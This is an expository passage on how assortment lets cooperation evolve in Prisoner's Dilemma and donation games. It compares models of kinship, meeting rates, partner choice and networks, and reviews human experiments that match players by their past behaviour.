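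A thought experiment separates assortment from kinship. Two different genes each make a bacterium release a useful enzyme, which lowers its own fitness. An experimenter pairs each carrier of one gene with a carrier of the other, and pairs non-producers with each other. Both genes spread, although no carrier helps another carrier of the same gene. The help can even be suicidal. If each carrier bursts to release the enzyme with probability s, its expected payoff is s(1 − s) times the benefit, because it must survive while its partner dies. Fletcher and Doebeli admit that the setup is artificial, but it shows that for a gene for helping to spread, its carriers must receive help, though not necessarily from carriers of the same gene.

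They also distinguish causes of assortment, such as limited dispersal and kin recognition, from ways of counting its effects. One can count a benefit when it leaves the helper or when it reaches the recipient, and both methods give the same answer about which gene spreads. In *Transforming the Dilemma*, Taylor and Nowak likewise find that all five of their mechanisms work through assortment, but they call it a consequence of a mechanism, not a mechanism itself. On either view, one still has to explain where the assortment comes from.

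### Payoffs conditional on one's own strategy

In *Altruism, Inclusive Fitness, and "The Logic of Decision"* (2002), the philosopher Brian Skyrms finds the same calculation in decision theory, where he compares two ways to calculate an expected payoff. The statistician Leonard Savage weighted each outcome by the probability of the circumstances that lead to it, regardless of the person's own act. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey weighted it by the probability of those circumstances given that act. Savage's method fits random mixing, where both types meet cooperators with probability x. Jeffrey's fits every other case, because a cooperator then meets a cooperator with probability p, and a defector meets one with probability q. The averages pR + (1 − p)S and qT + (1 − q)P are Jeffrey's conditional expectations, and in the donation game they give Hamilton's rule with α as the relatedness.

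Philosophers dispute Jeffrey's method as a guide to choice. Under it, cooperating in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma can be the better choice for a self-interested player if it is good evidence that a similar partner will also cooperate. Critics object that the player's choice does not change what the partner does. This objection does not apply to a population of fixed types, because nobody is choosing and p and q are the proportions in which the types actually meet.

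Skyrms uses the comparison to show how a modified payoff table can mislead. If clones always meet their own type, with T = 7, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 1, cooperators earn 3 and defectors 2, so cooperators take over. But the inclusive table described earlier, which adds the partner's payoff to one's own, gives each player 6 for mutual cooperation, 8 in a mixed pair and 4 for mutual defection. Those payoffs would imply a snowdrift game with a stable mixture of two-thirds cooperators. As with siblings, the table would be right only for clones who randomize separately.

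### How far one number goes

In the donation game, cooperators earn αb − c more per encounter than defectors in every model that averages payoffs. Two such models with the same assortment α at every cooperator frequency x have the same equilibria, whether the assortment comes from kinship, meeting rates or labels.

For other payoffs, α is enough only if pair balance holds, because x and α then determine p and q. Suppose half the population cooperates, with standard payoffs and r_CD = 1. If r_CC = 9 and r_DD = 1, then p = 0.9 and q = 0.5. If we swap the two rates, then p = 0.5 and q = 0.1. In both cases α is 0.4, but cooperators earn 0.3 less than defectors in the first population and 0.1 more in the second. For the same p − q, cooperators do better relative to defectors when both probabilities are low, because a defector gains more from having a cooperating partner than a cooperator does.

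When individuals have unequal numbers of partners and their payoffs add up, the number of encounters matters as well as their mix. On fixed networks, α can mislead even if everyone has the same number of encounters, because a cooperator's neighbors get its help and also compete with it or its offspring for places. Fletcher and Doebeli state their principle in terms of net effects on reproduction, so one could defend it by counting each lost place as a cost. The principle would then hold, but applying it would require knowing more than who meets whom.

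Van Cleve and Akçay (2014), in *Pathways to social evolution*, raise a further difficulty, which arises when partners respond to each other. In their model pairs play the donation game many times. Each individual has a preferred move, but with probability ρ it copies its partner's last move instead. If individuals also meet their own type with an extra probability r, cooperators spread when

b/c > (1 + rρ)/(r + ρ).

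The benefit must be more than twice the cost when r = 1/2 and there is no copying, or when ρ = 1/2 and meeting is random. When both are 1/2, the benefit must be more than 1.25 times the cost, whereas adding r and ρ would give a threshold of 1. The product rρ appears because copying changes how much help each type gives as well as how much it receives. A defector who copies sometimes bears the cost c, and a cooperator who copies sometimes avoids it. Van Cleve and Akçay conclude, against Fletcher and Doebeli, that relatedness and responsiveness have distinct effects that a simple index of assortment does not easily capture. Their objection concerns repeated play. In a one-shot game between fixed types, ρ is zero and the formula reduces to Hamilton's rule.

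### Whether cooperators can spread when rare

In both the meeting-rate model and the model of longer-lasting pairs, the odds that a cooperator's partner cooperates are K times the odds for a defector. Let w = q/(1 − q) be the defector's odds. Then p = Kw/(1 + Kw) and q = w/(1 + w), and subtracting gives

α = (K − 1) / (K + 1 + Kw + 1/w).

When cooperators are rare, w is close to zero and 1/w is huge. When defectors are rare, Kw is huge. So for any fixed K, α falls to zero at both ends of x. It is largest where Kw + 1/w is smallest, which is at w = 1/√K. The sum there is 2√K, and the peak is

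α = (K − 1)/(√K + 1)² = (√K − 1)/(√K + 1).

In the donation game, cooperators can earn more than defectors at some x only if this peak exceeds c/b. Rearranging (√K − 1)/(√K + 1) > c/b gives

√K > (b + c)/(b − c),

which is the threshold found earlier by solving the quadratic. This derivation does not depend on how K divides between r_CC and r_DD, or on whether it comes from meeting rates or from durations.

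A constant α works differently. With pair balance, the K that produces a given α is

K = 1 + α/[(1 − α)²x(1 − x)].

For α = 1/3, K is 4 when half the population cooperates, about 77 when 1% does and about 750 when 0.1% does. The rarer cooperators are, therefore, the more often they must meet each other, relative to chance, to keep the same α. If αb > c, cooperators' advantage persists as x approaches zero, and they can invade.

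Izquierdo and colleagues call a rule for who meets whom boundary-compatible if the probability of meeting a type is zero when that type is absent. This property separates the two groups. Unequal meeting rates, longer-lasting pairs and choice among a few candidates all have it. A constant α does not, because an individual would meet its own type with probability of at least α even when that type is absent. Taken literally, this is impossible, so a constant α can apply when a type's share is small but not when it is zero.

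The appropriate description depends on the biology. Assortment by common descent can keep α from falling when cooperators are rare. The first cooperating mutant has no cooperating siblings, but each of its offspring has the usual chance of having one. Limited dispersal has a similar effect once a cooperator has left a few offspring nearby. Fletcher and Doebeli note that Hamilton already saw limited dispersal as a way for rare cooperators to get started.

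Individuals who must find partners in the general population lack this advantage. When cooperators are rare, one who inspects ten candidates is ten times as likely to find another cooperator, but the chance is still tiny. Making pairs of cooperators last longer helps little because there are so few of them. Křivan and Cressman point out that as a type becomes rare, the number of pairs made up entirely of that type falls with the square of its share, while the number of mixed pairs falls only in proportion to it. Imperfect labels, as in Bergstrom's model, are also of little use at this stage.

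The two kinds of model therefore predict different outcomes for a population that has lost most of its cooperators. If assortment comes from descent and exceeds the threshold, the cooperators recover, but if it comes from search, choice or lasting pairs, they recover only if their frequency is still above the barrier.

### Crossing the barrier

In a small population, chance alone can lift cooperators above the barrier, as in the models with noise. The same can happen in a large population divided into colonies. Suppose ten random individuals found each colony, which then grows before the game begins to affect reproduction. With the standard payoffs and r_CC = r_DD = 3, the barrier is at 21%, so a colony needs at least three cooperators among its founders. If 2% of the wider population cooperates, about one colony in 1,160 starts above the barrier. If 5% does, about one in 87 does. Such a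 colony settles at 66% cooperators with an average payoff of 2.55, while a colony of defectors earns 1. If colonies that earn more send out more founders, cooperators become more common among the founders of the next colonies, and more of those colonies start above the barrier.

Taylor and Nowak analyze competition between groups directly, using a model by Traulsen and Nowak. The population has m groups of at most n individuals, who play only within their group and whose offspring stay there. A group that reaches its maximum size occasionally splits in two, and a random group then dies. A new strategy must first take over one group and then spread from group to group. When payoffs have a weak effect and m and n are large, the combined result is the same as under random mixing with the payoff table for constant α, where

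α = m/(m + n).

With the standard payoffs, cooperators and defectors coexist if the number of groups is less than the number of places in each group but more than half of it. With more groups than that, cooperators take over.

Kinship can also lower a barrier without removing it. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, suppose that a quarter of everyone's encounters are with relatives who play the same strategy, and that the rest follow the meeting rates r_CC = r_DD = 3. Then α is 1/4 plus three quarters of the α that the meeting rates produce. It reaches the required 1/3 when less than 5% of the population cooperates, compared with 18% without relatives. Kinship could not support cooperation by itself here, because more than a third of encounters would have to be with relatives, but far fewer cooperators have to arise by chance to cross the barrier.

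A barrier also makes the outcome depend on history. Cooperators may become common while families live close together and then persist after the population starts to mix, because partner choice or lasting pairs can maintain a mixture of cooperators and defectors that they could not have started. In that case, the present pattern of encounters does not explain how cooperation began.

### The models side by side

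In the table, k is the number of candidates in one row and the number of neighbors in two others. The share of correct labels is a, and φ_CC and φ_CD are the fractions of possible links that exist. "Mixture above a barrier" means that cooperators and defectors coexist if there are enough cooperators at the start.

| Model | Source of assortment | α when cooperators are rare | Payoff count | Donation game | Standard payoffs |
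|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random mixing | none | 0 | average | defectors take over | defectors take over |
| Relatives | common descent | keeps its full value | average | cooperators take over if α > c/b | coexistence without a barrier if 1/3 < α < 1/2; cooperators take over from 1/2 |
| Unequal meeting rates | like meets like more readily | falls to 0 | average per encounter | mixture above a barrier if √K > (b + c)/(b − c) | mixture above a barrier if K > 5.95 |
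| Longer-lasting pairs | like pairs stay together | falls to 0 | average per round | same threshold, different mixture | same threshold, different mixture |
| Links made and broken | links between cooperators last | falls to 0 | total over links | two stable ends if 1 − φ_CD/φ_CC > c/b | two stable ends if φ_CC > (5/3)φ_CD |
| Choice among k candidates | players pick their own type | falls to 0 | average over encounters a player starts | mixture above a barrier if 1 − 2^(1−k) > c/b | mixture above a barrier if k is at least 2 |
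| Imperfect labels | those who look cooperative pair up | falls to 0 | one partner each | mixture above a barrier if (2a − 1)² > c/b | mixture above a barrier if a is above about 0.825 |
| Fixed network, death–birth | offspring settle next door | stays at 1/(k − 1) | average or total | cooperators take over if b > kc | defectors take over if k is at least 3 |
| Fixed network, birth–death | offspring settle next door | stays at 1/(k − 1) | average or total | defectors take over | defectors take over |

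None of the models in the table has a stable mixture in the donation game that a few cooperators could reach from a population of defectors. That would require α to be above c/b when cooperators are rare and below it when they are common. In these models, as cooperators become more common, α either stays constant or rises from zero and then falls. Among relatives with the standard payoffs, cooperators and defectors can coexist even if cooperators start out rare, because a player gains more by defecting against a cooperator than against a defector.

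### Solving the dilemma or replacing it

If cooperators persist because of who meets whom, one can say either that assortment has solved the Prisoner's Dilemma or that the population is no longer playing one.

*Transforming the Dilemma* supports the second reading. It represents kin selection, group selection, networks, and direct and indirect reciprocity (helping those who have helped oneself or others) as changes to the payoff table, then analyzes each new table as if individuals met at random. At α = 0.4, for example, the standard payoffs become those of a snowdrift game. *Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes* (Ito and Tanimoto, 2018) tracks such changes with two measures, one for the temptation to exploit a cooperator and one for the risk of being exploited by a defector. According to their 2020 correction, all five mechanisms can change the class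 of game, but the two forms of reciprocity weaken only the temptation, while the other three weaken both the temptation and the risk.

In Taylor and Nowak's payoff tables for reciprocity, P − S stays positive, so defection remains the better reply to defection and rare cooperators cannot invade. In their tables for kin, groups and networks, P − S can be negative, which allows rare cooperators to invade.

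Taylor and Nowak's model of unequal meeting rates does not fit this approach, as they say in their 2006 paper. A fixed payoff table with random meeting allows only one interior equilibrium, and their model has two when K is above the threshold. The entries of the table could change with x, as α does, but then the same population would move from a Prisoner's Dilemma to a snowdrift game and back as cooperators became more common.

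On the other reading, the payoffs stay the same and only their weights change. Skyrms calculates this way, as do Fletcher and Doebeli, and Jensen and Rigos (2018) in *Evolutionary games and matching rules*. Jensen and Rigos treat the rule that forms groups as separate from the payoffs and prove that, for any payoffs, some rule leads to the highest average fitness. With the standard payoffs, one such rule is to pair like only with like. Everyone then ends up cooperating and earns 3, while a mixed pair averages 2.5.

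Players in the stable mixture with r_CC = r_DD = 3 still face a Prisoner's Dilemma. Both types earn 2.55 on average. A cooperator who defected against the same partners would earn 4.40, while a defector who cooperated with its own partners would earn only 1.16. Each player therefore does better by defecting against whoever it meets, as the definition of the game requires. Defectors do not take over because no one in the model switches strategy while keeping the same partners. A newborn defector, or someone who starts to copy one, also gets a defector's typical partners.

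Tarnita and Traulsen (2025), in *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory or “When not to think cooperation”*, describe a case in which the name really does stop fitting. The replicator equation assumes that types differ only in what they earn from the game. They let each type also have its own growth rate, r₁ for cooperators and r₂ for defectors, which it would have without any interactions. The numbers n₁ and n₂ change at the rates

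dn₁/dt = n₁(r₁ − 3n₁ − 5n₂)

dn₂/dt = n₂(r₂ + n₁ − 4n₂).

The effects of encounters are ordered as in a Prisoner's Dilemma, with T = 1, R = −3, P = −4 and S = −5. If both types have a growth rate of 1, defectors take over. If the cooperators' rate, r₁, is more than 25% higher than the defectors', the two types coexist. At r₁ = 2, the stable mixture has 37.5% cooperators.

Tarnita and Traulsen's laboratory example is yeast that releases invertase, an enzyme that turns sucrose into the more useful glucose. About 99% of the glucose diffuses away to other cells, so researchers expected cells that make no invertase to take over, but the two types coexisted. Tarnita and Traulsen attribute this largely to the 1% that producers keep, which lets rare producers grow faster than nonproducers when sucrose is the only food. They argue that it is misleading to call such a system a Prisoner's Dilemma, or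 even to call the two types cooperators and defectors.

This argument is about growth rates rather than pairing, and the earlier test separates the two. At the mixture with r₁ = 2, an individual that switched type while everything around it stayed the same would grow no faster, because its growth rate would change along with its payoffs. The game also changes if cooperators produce more together than the sum of their separate contributions, which Van Cleve and Akçay call synergy. If two cooperators in the donation game each receive a bonus larger than c, cooperation becomes the better reply to cooperation, and the game is a stag hunt regardless of who meets whom.

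Assortment alone does not remove the incentive to defect, so a transformed payoff table shows where a population is heading but not what an individual would gain by acting differently. The distinction matters most for people, who can change their behavior from one encounter to the next. In a one-shot game, defecting gives a person the higher payoff against any given partner, however strongly cooperators cluster in the population, so a self-interested person will cooperate only if that choice affects whom they meet.

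## Experiments in which people are matched by behaviour

Several experiments give people a reason to cooperate by making cooperators more likely to meet each other. In some, players can leave a partner. In others, a computer pairs players who have behaved alike, or players add and cut links in a network. These are not strictly one-shot games, because the same people play many rounds. A control group usually plays the same game without the change in matching.

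### Leaving a partner who defects

The experiment by Zhang and colleagues comes closest to testing the opting-out model. They had 264 students at Beijing Normal University play a game equivalent to the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, and analyzed the first 60 rounds. In three of the five groups, either partner could end the pair after any round. The computer also split one pair in six after each round, even if both partners wanted to stay. In one control group, only the computer could split pairs, and in the other, everyone got a new partner every round.

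| Group | Cooperation, all 60 rounds | First 10 rounds | Last 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| New partner every round | 32% | 39% | 28% |
| Players can leave | 56% | 56% | 58% |
| Only the computer splits pairs | 72% | 64% | 80% |

Cooperation held steady when players could leave, but it was higher still when they could not, probably because a defector who leaves escapes retaliation.

The opting-out model, in which nobody stays with a defector, predicts 82% cooperators in this experiment, but the observed share was 56%. The students stayed with a cooperating partner 92% of the time and with a defecting partner 53% of the time. Zhang and colleagues attribute the lower share of cooperators to this tolerance of defectors and to players who responded to defection by defecting instead of leaving.

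After each round, players chose to end 10% of cooperating pairs, 56% of mixed pairs and 67% of defecting pairs. Including the pairs that the computer split, these rates give average durations of about 4, 1.6 and 1.4 rounds, so K is about 2.2, well below the 4 that fixed types need to coexist at these payoffs. The calculation is rough because players changed their moves between rounds, but it suggests that the steady 56% cooperation rate was not the model's mixture and that something else sustained it, such as the wish to keep a good partner. Many students also cooperated in the control group, where partners changed constantly and there was no assortment.

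### Pairing people by their past moves

Assortment can also come from the matching procedure. Yang, Yue and Yu (2007), in *The rise of cooperation in correlated matching prisoners dilemma*, compared random matching with a rule that pairs players who have behaved alike. Yang and Yue (2019) added a third treatment. The cooperation rates for the first two treatments are the same in both papers, so the later paper is not an independent replication.

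The three treatments involved 210 students in Taiwan, in 15 sessions of 14 people. The payoffs were T = 12, R = 8, P = 3 and S = 1. Under history matching, the computer scored each player's last five moves, with the most weight on recent ones, then ranked the players and paired neighbors in the ranking. Players knew the rule but not their partner's score. In the third treatment, two computer players that always cooperated joined the group. The students knew that each computer player would make the same move throughout, but not which move.

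Before the matching rules took effect, each group played five rounds without feedback, in which 36% to 41% of moves in each treatment were cooperative. The next table shows the cooperation rates in rounds 6 to 23 of the main game.

| Treatment | Cooperation in each of the five sessions | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Random matching | 14%, 18%, 21%, 22%, 26% | 20% |
| History matching | 8%, 14%, 33%, 41%, 41% | 27% |
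| History matching with two computer cooperators | 38%, 42%, 49%, 57%, 62% | 49% |

Students who cooperated more earned less under random matching (a correlation of −0.58) but more under history matching (0.78). History matching still did not reliably raise cooperation. Three of its sessions had more cooperation than every random-matching session, and two had less. The median cooperation rate did not differ significantly between the two kinds of matching, but the variation across sessions did.

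Students who always made the same move would not have produced this split, although it looks like the effect of an invasion barrier. The ranking would have left at most one mixed pair, so cooperators would have earned more than defectors whenever the group had between 2 and 12 cooperators. Groups in which about 40% of moves were cooperative should therefore all have become almost fully cooperative. Real players often changed their moves, and someone who cooperates only some of the time gets a middling score and an unpredictable partner, which makes the matching much less reliable than it would be for players who never change.

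*Cooperation in viscous populations* reports an experiment in which subjects repeatedly chose between two groups, one of which offered a smaller gain from defecting. They met members of their own group more often than under random matching. Joining the group with the smaller gain could signal a willingness to cooperate. Cooperators and defectors separated, and cooperation rose sharply as this bias in matching increased.

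People who know how the matching works may cooperate just to get better partners. *Assortment, but not knowledge of assortment, affects cooperation and individual success* separates that motive from the effect of the matching itself. In each session, 16 subjects played a public goods game in groups of four, and the computer doubled all contributions and shared them equally. Assortment affected both cooperation and earnings, but telling people about it affected neither.

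### Networks that players can change

*Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans* (Rand, Arbesman and Christakis, 2011) reports an experiment in which people recruited online played in groups of about 20, with each player linked at first to about a fifth of the others. *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks* (Jordan, Rand and colleagues, 2013) describes the rules and reanalyzes the data. A cooperator paid 50 points per neighbor to give each neighbor 100. Players made one choice for all their neighbors. After each round, the game continued with probability 0.8.

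In one control condition the links stayed fixed, and in the other the computer reshuffled them every round. In the two remaining conditions, the computer picked 10% or 30% of all pairs after each round. It told one member of each pair what the other had just done, and that member could then add or cut the link between them.

Cooperation declined in both controls and when 10% of pairs could change, but not when 30% could. At 30%, players tended to cut links with defectors and form links with cooperators. Most changes at first added links, but by the fifth round players were forming and breaking links about equally often.

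Payoffs in this game add up over links, so the active-linking model predicts that one type eventually takes over. But games lasted only five rounds on average, which is too short to tell a lasting mixture from a slow drift toward one type.

In *Cooperation and assortativity with dynamic partner updating*, Wang, Suri and Watts (2012) gave players more control over their partners. Groups of 24 played 12 rounds, and everyone could see everyone else's last five moves. Players chose whom to approach. A new link needed the consent of both players, but either could cut a link alone. Depending on the game, players could make one, three or five changes every one, three or six rounds. In the control games, the links never changed. 108 people took part in the 94 games, so the average participant played about 21 games.

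When players could change links at least every three rounds, 80% to 100% of them cooperated for most of the game, while cooperation declined steadily in fixed networks. Even one change every three rounds had a clear effect, whereas infrequent updating had failed in the earlier experiment. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to their players' freedom to choose partners and to the need for consent.

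The researchers measured assortment by counting the links between two cooperators, between two defectors and between unlike players, then comparing each share with the share expected if the same players were placed at random in the network. For most of the game, cooperators had more links with each other than expected and fewer with defectors. Defectors had about as many links with each other as expected.

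Cooperators came to be linked with each other mainly by avoiding new links with defectors rather than by cutting old ones. Only 10% of changes removed a link, and cooperators accepted about 40% of defectors' proposals. In the games with three or five changes per round, almost everyone was linked to everyone else by the fourth round, so cooperators had little chance to separate themselves from defectors. When a few players defected in later rounds, cooperators started defecting too instead of cutting their links to those players, and cooperation collapsed.

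Wang and colleagues suspected the payoffs, and changed two of them.

| | Original payoffs | Modified payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| T, R, P, S | 7, 4, 1, −1 | 7, 4, −1, −5 |
| Games | 82 | 12 |
| Share of changes that cut a link | 10% | 22% |

Under the original payoffs, a cooperator lost 1 point from a link to a defector and gained 4 from a new link to a cooperator. Since players could change only a limited number of links, cooperators did better by adding links than by cutting them. Defectors earned a point from each other, so they had no reason to cut links either. The modified payoffs reversed both incentives. In seven of nine games with changing links, cooperation then exceeded 90% in at least 9 of the 12 rounds. Assortment was small at first, since nearly everyone cooperated, but rose steeply near the end as cooperators cut off the first defectors. As in the theory of total payoffs, the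 outcome depended on how each payoff compared with the zero that players earn without a link.

*Quality versus quantity of social ties in experimental cooperative networks (2013)* reports that cooperation among 1,529 people in 90 networks was highest when links changed at an intermediate rate. When links changed too slowly, people kept many of them, even with defectors. Wang and colleagues saw no decline in cooperation at high rates, though the benefit of additional changes shrank quickly.

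A larger experiment with 2,675 people, *Cooperation, clustering, and assortative mixing in dynamic networks*, varied both the network and what players knew about each other's reputations. Reputation influenced whom people chose as partners, but the level of cooperation depended only on whether links could change. Initial clustering, the tendency of a player's neighbors to be linked to each other, predicted cooperation in fixed networks but not in changing ones. The finding for fixed networks conflicts with *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments* (Suri and Watts, 2011), which found no significant difference in contributions across five fixed networks of 24 players, ranging from separate cliques to random links.

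### How far people resemble fixed types

The models require individuals to keep their strategies long enough for assortment to be beneficial, and people do this to some extent. In Yang and Yue's data, students who cooperated more often in the opening rounds without feedback tended to cooperate more often later. Under random and history matching, individual cooperation rates also peaked near both extremes, so part of the population behaved much like cooperators and defectors.

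But people also respond to their partners and plan ahead, and much of the extra cooperation seems to come from this. With the original payoffs, cooperation in Wang and colleagues' changing networks fell in the last rounds to the level seen in fixed networks, though nothing about the matching had changed. Players knew that the game was about to end and that new partners would soon be of no use. A population of people who always cooperate or always defect would not react to the approaching end.

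Jordan and colleagues conclude that in the networks with frequent changes, defectors were fairly likely to start cooperating whatever their neighbors did, perhaps to attract new partners. Averaged over all rounds, though, defectors in these networks switched to cooperating more often if more of their neighbors had cooperated. In the models, by contrast, cooperators spread only by earning more.

Assortment can even arise without sorting by type. Smith et al. (2018), in *Hunter-Gatherers Maintain Assortativity in Cooperation despite High Levels of Residential Change*, followed hunter-gatherers who often moved between camps. The best predictor of a person's cooperation was the average cooperation of their current campmates. People in the same camp cooperated at similar levels because they adjusted to each other, which Smith et al. consider inconsistent with models of stable cooperative and selfish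 types. A measured α above zero therefore doesn't show that cooperators found each other.

### Looking for the barrier

None of these experiments varied the starting share of cooperators to see whether a small minority dies out. Zhang and colleagues' students began at 56% cooperation, far above the model's barrier of 18%.

Yang and Yue come nearest to isolating the effect of a higher starting share of cooperators. They interpret the computer cooperators as a push that lifts a group over the barrier, and their treatment raised cooperation in every session above the level in the random sessions. But the computer players also changed the students' expectations, because the students knew that some of their partners might be programmed to defect forever. Yang and Yue suggest this could have driven people away from constant defection. The students also had limited direct contact with the computer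 cooperators. After five rounds, the two computer cooperators had the top score and met each other unless a student had cooperated in all of the last five rounds. The treatment therefore doesn't isolate the effect of a higher starting share.

Computer players can still help set up a test. Suri and Watts placed artificial players in their networks who always contributed everything or always contributed nothing. Shirado and Christakis (2020), in *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, ran games with 1,024 people in 64 networks and added programs that intervened in people's choice of partners. Cooperation rose from 60.4% at the start to 79.4% at the end. An experiment can also build in the rule for leaving. In *A neurocognitive mechanism for increased cooperation during group formation*, partners were more likely to leave participants who had recently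 defected more.

A direct test would need to fix the starting share of cooperators and keep people from changing moves during a pairing. One way is to divide the opting-out game into blocks of many rounds. For the first block, the experimenter assigns each person to cooperate or defect, and a computer plays the moves and leaves any partner who defects. At the end of the block, people see what each type earned on average and choose their own type for the next. The table shows the predicted earnings per round in the first block for b = 3 and c = 1, with the cooperators' figure first.

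| Starting share of cooperators | New partner every round | Cooperating pairs last 6 rounds | Cooperating pairs last 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.70, 0.30 | −0.02, 0.22 | 0.58, 0.16 |
| 30% | −0.10, 0.90 | 0.72, 0.55 | 1.18, 0.35 |

If people choose the type that earned more and cooperating pairs last six rounds, cooperation should collapse when 10% of people start as cooperators but grow when 30% do. If the pairs last 20 rounds, cooperation should grow from both starting shares, because the tipping point drops from 18% to 4%. Varying the duration matters because cooperation could also collapse from a low start if people cooperate only when others do, but that habit alone would not move the tipping point.

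Each population yields only one outcome, whatever its size, so the test would need many separate populations for each cell of the table. The populations would also have to be fairly large, because in a group of 20, a starting share of 10% is just two cooperators, and their payoffs would depend heavily on whether they happened to meet.
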